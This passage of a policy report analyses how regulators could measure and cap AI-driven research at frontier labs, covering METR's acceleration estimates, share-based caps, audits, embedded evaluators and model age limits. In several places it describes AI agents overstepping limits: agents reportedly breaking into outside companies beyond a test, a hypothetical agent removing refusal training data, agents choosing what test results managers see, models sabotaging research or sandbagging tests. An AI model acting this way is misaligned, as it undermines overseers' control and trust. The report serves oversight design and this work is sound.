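But the new code may be less valuable per line. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for the tasks they completed. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa then estimates an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also write programs they barely need, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

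Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. According to Redwood Research's post, an uplift of four is very unlikely.

An uplift in people's work differs from a speed-up in the company's progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace.

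### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic used much better data than counts of code. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

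Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and data on how efficiently it trained its models. METR also saw how much Anthropic spent on running agents, as well as internal surveys and documents about autonomous research, and interviewed about fifteen staff members. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

According to thezvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that helping others go faster would increase the risks METR worries about. METR acknowledges that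 the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute.

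The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

That interval does not cover every uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method of analysis. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

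The result also depends on models that outsiders could not test. On thezvi's reading, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument is much harder to defend once Anthropic's recent internal models are included.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 percent refers to the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate, instead of twice that rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, and McCandlish says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding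 up Anthropic's research.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In the informal polls that METR gave little weight, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain in labour with unchanged compute would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Either the staff overestimated their gains or other parts of research limited the benefit more than the formula assumes.

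METR looked at algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The study could also be wrong about the acceleration itself. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, write that the gain may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or to reasons Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. It may instead have underestimated the acceleration if growth has picked up further in recent months, or if the index misses some of the models' practical effects.

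### Faster people, unchanged readings

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through fully autonomous contributions. A cap on autonomous work could therefore have missed most of the speedup, whichever basis it used.

Suppose better assistance lets people at the example laboratory finish twice as many tasks and make twice as many decisions in the same 16,000 hours. They direct the work closely, and the agents' autonomous work does not change.

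| Basis | Autonomous share before | Autonomous share after |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 70% | 54% |
| Experiment compute for unasked runs | 15% | 15% |
| Consequential decisions made by agents alone | 5% | 3% |
| Human-hour equivalents | 30% | 30% |

People's output has doubled, but every share has stayed the same or fallen. The human-hour cap does not reflect the change because a person's hour counts as one hour however much AI helps. The cap therefore limits speed only in the autonomous part of the work.

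The inference share would probably rise, because assistants also run on chips. If they used another 100,000 chip-hours, the share would rise from 20 to 27 percent, though it does not separate autonomous work from assistance. A regulator could count all close collaboration as autonomous, but the cap would then have covered over 90 percent of Anthropic's work in August.

Some of what Anthropic's staff call assistance may be autonomous work. A researcher might give agents twenty small jobs a day, leave them alone until they finish and combine the results herself. METR could reasonably describe this as assistance with her project, but it would add twenty autonomous tasks to a task count. A cap that counted such small jobs might have caught part of the acceleration, while one that counted only whole research projects would have caught almost none.

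METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, so a cap that did little in 2026 could still limit a later source of acceleration. But speed should be a concern even before AI reaches full autonomy. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

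### Limiting acceleration directly

A regulator could instead limit acceleration itself, by forbidding a company to improve its models more than, say, twice as fast as in a base period. This would cover AI that assists human researchers as well as AI that works autonomously. The company could choose how to slow down, for example by using fewer agents or by moving chips from research to serving customers.

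Anthropic's own threshold, two years of progress in one year, shows how hard such a limit would be to enforce. In August, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

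The experts did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Based on METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

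Nobody could reliably enforce a limit of 2, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A limit of 3 is above the interval, so Anthropic would probably have complied, but that limit would allow three years of progress in one.

The choice of base period also affects how fast later progress looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If that acceleration took place before the base period ended, the base rate already includes part of it, and later progress looks slower than it would against an earlier base period.

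This acceleration also shows that faster progress need not come from AI doing research. A limit on all acceleration could penalise a company whose researchers had a good idea. A limit on only AI's contribution would require estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent (METR's guess) of the extra speed, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2 divided by 1.2). If AI supplied half of the extra speed, the factor is about 1.3.

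Such a limit would also take effect late, because benchmark scores become available only once a model exists, after the research that produced it is over. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models in METR's study finished training between July and October, and METR published its results in November. A company close to its limit could slow its measured progress by delaying a large training run or postponing testing, while its researchers continued as before. Shares of tasks or compute can at least be calculated every month from records of the research itself.

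### Signs of weakening oversight

A limit on acceleration does not address oversight, and task totals are not a much better guide to it.

In one hypothetical laboratory, agents close 95 percent of tasks, mostly bug fixes, answers to technical questions and log summaries, while people choose the experiments, read the test results and approve every change to the training recipe. In another, agents close only 20 percent of tasks, but they choose which experiments to run and which test results managers see before a release. The second laboratory has given up far more control despite its lower task share. A count of consequential decisions would show this if it included choosing what managers see.

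The OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies in July were taking an evaluation that people had assigned, so a ticket system might have recorded their work as a single task. The danger came from their choice to go beyond the test environment, which a decision log should treat as an extension of their access. If the agents never recorded that choice, an auditor would have to find it in their activity logs.

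Experiments that agents launch unasked are another useful sign. A person who requests an experiment has stated its purpose and is probably waiting for the result, but an unasked experiment may lack both safeguards. Suppose an agent responsible for reducing training costs tries leaving out the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The run is cheaper, scores on other tasks stay the same, and the agent recommends the change. In a task count, this would appear as one more closed ticket. With a compute log that recorded requests, an auditor could see that nobody had asked for the training run and look at what it produced.

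A reason to count ordinary tasks as well is that many small changes can weaken oversight without any consequential decision. Suppose a laboratory's staff have read all its training code, and each month agents replace 5 percent of it with code that nobody reads. If the replacements fall evenly across old and new code, people will have read only 54 percent of the code after a year and 29 percent after two. Kwa raises the similar possibility that researchers will no longer have time to read any code if AI makes coding fast enough.

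This would also undermine the decisions that people still make. A manager may spend hours on a proposal to change the training recipe and still misjudge it because nobody on the team knows how the surrounding code works. The laboratory could report that people make every consequential decision even as they become less able to make those decisions well. Comprehension audits could reveal the problem, but only in the parts of the system that auditors choose to examine.

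However, a task total doesn't measure how much work people have not read, which is what matters for oversight. If agents close 7,000 tasks and people read the changes from 6,500 of them, 500 remain unread. A laboratory whose agents close only 2,000 tasks, all unread, has four times as many unread tasks. A better measure would be the amount of merged work that nobody has read, perhaps weighted by human-hour equivalents so that a large change counts for more than a corrected typo. It would depend on honest records of what people had read.

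Assistance can weaken oversight too, even when people read the work and make the decisions. In the example where people's output doubled, they made 76 consequential decisions a month instead of 38 in the same working hours. If they spent the same total time on decisions, each one got half as much time, even though the agents' share of decisions had fallen from 5 to 3 percent.

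## Comparing the bases and using more than one

The example laboratory exceeds a 50 percent cap if the regulator counts tasks or running time. It complies on every other measure, in some cases by a wide margin.

| Measure | Agents' share | Under a 50% cap | Change in the agents' part that would reach the cap, if the rest stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 76% | Breach | Fall by 68% |
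| Tasks closed by agents alone | 70% | Breach | Fall by 57% |
| Decisions, including quick approvals | 40% | Complies | Grow to 1.5 times |
| Human-hour equivalents | 30% | Complies | Grow to 2.3 times |
| Research compute for running agents | 20% | Complies | Grow to 4 times |
| Experiment compute for unasked runs | 15% | Complies | Grow to 5.7 times |
| Decisions made by agents alone | 5% | Complies | Grow to 19 times |

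At any cap between 5 and 76 percent, the laboratory is over the limit on at least one measure and under it on another, so choosing a different percentage within that range would not settle whether it complies.

These figures are consistent because agents and people do different kinds of work. The agents' 7,000 tasks would have taken people an average of one hour each. People worked 16,000 hours, including the time they spent directing agents, and closed 3,000 tasks, which is more than five hours per task. Agents can therefore close most of the tasks while doing less than a third of the work, measured in human hours.

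The next table grades each measure on the three tests. The grades are judgements, and "good" under gaming means the measure is hard to game.

| Measure | Measurable | Resistant to gaming | Risk-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fair: auditors can agree within one laboratory but not across several | Poor: filing five jobs under one ticket cuts the share by more than half | Poor: a spelling correction counts as much as a deleted safety test |
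| Unasked experiments | Fair: logs record the chip time, but auditors must judge what each request covered | Fair: one vague request can cover hundreds of runs, though its text stays on record | Fair: large runs that nobody requested stand out, but small edits to training code do not |
| Inference compute | Good: auditors should agree once rules cover chip types, rollouts and monitoring | Fair: a laboratory can buy agent work from another company | Poor: close supervision does not lower it, and more efficient agents do |
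| Decisions | Poor: auditors can disagree about what was material and who decided | Poor: a manager can combine many approvals into one | Good for oversight, poor for speed |
| Running time | Good: logs record it, given a rule for subagents and waiting | Fair: faster chips shorten the hours without changing the work | Poor: useless hours count in full |
| Human-hour equivalents | Poor: reasonable yardsticks give anything from 18 to 47 percent | Fair: bundling has no effect, but a laboratory can pick a low rater or pad its human hours | Fair: long work counts for more, but a one-minute change counts for one minute |

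The main argument for using more than one measure is that the measures auditors can read most easily from logs have little to do with oversight, while the one most relevant to oversight is among the hardest to audit.

### What one measure reveals about another

Bundled tasks are easy to notice in the compute records. When the example laboratory files every five agent jobs under one ticket, its task share drops from 70 to 32 percent, but its agents still use 200,000 chip-hours. Inference per agent task therefore rises from about 29 chip-hours to 143. This increase doesn't prove bundling, since researchers may have started to delegate longer jobs, but it gives an auditor a reason to open some tickets.

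Review times help show whether people hired to approve agents' work are actually reviewing it. The 50 supervisors in the earlier example lowered the agents' share of human-hour equivalents from 30 to 23 percent. Their 8,000 hours would allow about 69 minutes for each of the 7,000 agent tasks. If the review software shows that they had each task open for only five minutes, they spent less than 600 of those hours on reviews. They could hide this by leaving tasks open for longer, so the auditor would also ask some of them to explain work they had approved, as in a comprehension audit.

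The compute log can also show that decisions are missing from the decision log. If every run above 50,000 chip-hours counts as a consequential decision, each such run should have an entry there. If a manager combines 14 approvals into one package, the decision log has 13 fewer entries, but other records still list the resulting runs and code changes separately.

Some patterns have an innocent explanation that the same figures cannot rule out. If the laboratory moves half of its agent work to another company's models, its inference share falls from 20 to 11 percent while its agents close as many tasks as before. The same happens if its agents become twice as efficient. Invoices from the other company would distinguish the two cases, so an auditor needs financial records as well as logs.

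Cross-checks fail if the measures depend on the same label. The task count, the human-hour equivalent and the unasked share all use a label that records whether a person requested the work or intervened in it. If the laboratory's software sends a routine "go ahead" in a researcher's name during every agent session, and the rule accepts this as human involvement, all three shares drop to zero and appear to confirm one another. The inference share and running time do not use the label, so they stay at 20 and 76 percent. A regulator who already uses task counts would learn more by adding one of those two than by adding human-hour equivalents.

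### Requiring every limit

A regulator could set a limit on every measure and require a laboratory to meet them all. With each limit at 50 percent, the limit on running time would be the strictest for the example laboratory, reducing its agents' hours from 49,600 a month to 16,000. If their output fell in proportion, they would close 43 percent of tasks and do 12 percent of the work in human-hour equivalents. The other limits would then have no effect, so the regulator would have to choose a separate percentage for each measure.

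Auditors would need all the records discussed so far: tickets, agent logs, chip accounts, decision logs, working hours and estimates of human time. Each added limit would also raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a laboratory is just within six limits, and each measure has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a breach in a given month. The chance of at least one false breach that month is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent.

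Auditing would be a heavier burden for small laboratories, relative to their size. To estimate the example laboratory's task share to within two percentage points, experts would need to read a sample of about 1,700 tasks. This would take 850 hours, equal to 5 percent of its researchers' working hours. A laboratory ten times as large would need a sample of only about 2,000 tasks, because precision depends mostly on the size of the sample rather than the total number of tasks. Reading those would take 1,000 hours, or 0.6 percent of the larger laboratory's working hours.

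### One limit, with other measures as triggers

Alternatively, the regulator could set the legal limit on one measure and order an audit when the others change unusually. The inference share suits the legal limit because auditors can measure it well. The regulator might cap it at 30 percent and send auditors if the task share, the unasked share or the amount of inference per task changes sharply within a quarter.

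Auditors would need fully verified accounts for only one measure. The laboratory could report the others itself, as long as it kept the underlying logs for inspection.

Many alarms would be false. As in the earlier examples, a month without a large training run would push up the unasked share, and a new automated code reviewer would push up the task share. Suppose a laboratory games its figures in 5 months out of 100, and the triggers catch four of those but also go off in a tenth of the other 95. About 13 or 14 audits would follow, and only four would find gaming. This may be acceptable if an audit takes a few days and carries no penalty, but not if each alarm stops research.

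Small laboratories would hit the triggers more often because a single project can shift their percentages. If a laboratory makes ten consequential decisions a month, each one changes its share by ten percentage points. Averaging over a quarter would reduce these swings. A large laboratory's percentages are steadier, but a small change can represent far more autonomous work, so its triggers should also include absolute amounts.

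Lifland and colleagues combine measures in a similar way, with binding minimum compute shares that the government would adjust after testing models' capabilities. They recognise that companies might train models to do badly on the tests, but think auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on research tasks and having AI systems check the company's research for signs of such training. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also combines limits on research compute with a tax on deployment above a certain level of capability.

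### A compute limit and a list of reserved decisions

The remaining design limits the chip time an agent can use for experiments nobody requested and reserves a list of decisions for people. The list is needed to prevent actions such as deleting a safety test, which uses almost no chip time. But an agent could run thousands of experiments without making a listed decision, and only the limit on chip time would restrict them.

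The example laboratory would comply with a 30 percent limit on experiments that nobody asked for, but the two decisions its agents made alone could still break the rule.

Auditors would need chip accounts, the text of requests for experiments, the agents' access permissions and a signed record of each reserved decision. They would also have to question people about a sample of those decisions. They would not need ticket counts or estimates of how long a person would have taken.

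False alarms would come mostly from the list. If an agent renames a file while reorganising the test suite, the software may report a deleted test. If an agent cuts off another agent's access at three in the morning because that other agent is behaving strangely, the rule should not treat this like expanding access. A good list would let agents make changes that only restrict other agents, then require a person to review those changes the next day.

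The list would burden small laboratories more, because the number of consequential decisions depends more on how many models a laboratory develops than on how many people it employs. Spending four hours on each of 40 decisions takes 1 percent of working time at the example laboratory, but 10 percent at a laboratory with ten researchers. A compute limit, like any cap, favours large laboratories if it is set as a percentage and small ones if it is set as a fixed amount.

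This design is probably the most practical of the three for protecting oversight, because it depends least on subjective estimates and directly forbids the most dangerous delegated choices. It would do little about the build-up of unread code or speed gains from assistance.

### Embedded evaluators

All three designs require someone outside the laboratory to see its internal records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside staff who work inside a company with access to some of its systems.

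Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

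This access could support much of the auditing for a cap, but METR's team may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's basic design). Without customer data, auditors might struggle to check whether chips the company lists as serving customers are secretly running research agents. They might also be unable to judge how important a change to the architecture was.

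The public would see less of the data behind a compute cap, because Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A regulator could enforce the cap by having evaluators certify compliance, but everyone else would have to trust the evaluators. CNA reports that experts worry about the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

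OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names the four assessors, whose assignments differ:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the work will cover training, evaluations and use inside the company.
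- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will probably test the company's monitors, according to thezvi.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments calls for measuring how much research AI agents do. Apollo's assignment may come closest, because records of how agents behave inside the company could also show which decisions they made without permission.

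Terms like those of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI would also make a cap difficult to enforce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the ones doing the most advanced research. It can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

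In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors in OpenAI's programme seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Anthropic used Slack messages to build its automation index, so assessors at OpenAI might not be able to produce a comparable one. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

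An earlier exercise shows that several companies can answer the same questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, after the companies approved what it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so it could serve as a template for collecting comparable figures. But a company close to its limit would have a strong reason to withhold approval or stop taking part.

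### Mandatory reporting

OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's growing ability to develop better AI. In September, it said it would keep reporting its own progress even without such a requirement, while protecting security and proprietary information. Its chief scientist also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown that month, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

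On November 18, OpenAI repeated its call for mandatory reporting, while its own figures remained voluntary. Those figures show why a reporting requirement would need exact definitions. Infobae specifies that October's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher were per *calendar* day. If researchers worked only on weekdays, that is about 8 per working day, which is the figure to compare with August's 3.1.

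Reports would also have to be frequent. According to Infobae, a typical OpenAI researcher's spending on agents rose by 62 percent between September and October. If inference compute at the example laboratory grew that fast while compute for experiments stayed the same, inference's share of research compute would rise from 20 to 29 percent in one month and to 40 percent in two. With annual reports, a breach of a 30 percent cap could go unnoticed for most of a year.

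Self-reporting can mislead even when none of the figures are false. According to Chan and Huamani, METR saw Anthropic's private data and concluded that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A reporting law would therefore work better if evaluators could compare the published figures with the underlying records.

The proposed federal laws would collect different information. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. These reports could reveal choices that agents made outside their permissions and that a decision log had missed, but they would not show what share of research was autonomous. Fist and colleagues want disclosure of such figures to stay voluntary.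 They found in August that most information about automated research was under no disclosure requirement.

By late November 2026, the evaluators had access on terms they had negotiated with the companies. The public arrangements did not commit either company to have outsiders measure and enforce a share of autonomous research. Anthropic's arrangement with METR could perhaps expand to include this without giving METR a new kind of access. OpenAI would have to widen both what its assessors examine and what they may see.

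### Limiting research to older models

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project have also proposed a rule that doesn't use shares. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. With a nine-month wait, the three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's study that finished training between July and October 2026 could begin research between April and July 2027. Another version would set a maximum capability score instead of a minimum age, but Lifland and colleagues consider it more complicated.

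Hiring supervisors or running extra experiments would not loosen an age limit, because it has no denominator. Unlike a cap on autonomous work, an age limit also applies when a model only assists a researcher. Anthropic's staff described such assistance as the main way AI had sped up their research.

The rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast as before, a nine-month-old model is as far behind the newest one as an 18-month-old model used to be. Because the rule restricts companies less when progress is slow, Lifland and colleagues hope that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself might accept it. In their modelling, the rule allows faster progress than minimum compute shares do while AI is less capable, and slower progress later.

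Delaying a model's use in research would also delay its first opportunity to sabotage that research or train its successor to share its goals. The public might receive new models before the laboratory used them for research, which would give society more time to respond. But an age limit does not control how much research older agents do or how closely people supervise them. The example laboratory could comply while older agents closed 70 percent of its tasks and deleted a safety test, so it would still need something like a list of reserved decisions.

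Compliance is difficult to measure because auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, then look at what a newer model was doing and judge whether it was conducting or assisting such research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible "with some iteration". Some cases are easy, such as an agent that rewrites the training code. It is harder to classify a model that repairs a general software library used by the training code, or one that explains a statistical method to an engineer.

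A cap could restrict testing, because evaluators may have to let a new model do some research to find out whether it can automate research. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to game. As an alternative, they suggest allowing AI safety research only within a fixed compute allocation and requiring the company to publish the results.

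A model's age can also be unclear. If a company trains a model in January and improves it with more reinforcement learning in September, the regulator has to decide which date counts. Counting from January would let companies keep upgrading an officially old model, but counting from September would discourage them from fixing safety problems, because even a small correction would restart the nine-month wait.

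Compute accounts could help with enforcement, and Dean and Larsen discuss using theirs to verify delays of this kind. Auditors could search the log for recent models that started training runs. They would find it harder to spot a researcher who describes a problem to a recent model, reads its answer and writes the code herself. The log would contain a conversation but no research job, so auditors would have to read the conversation to recognise it as assistance.
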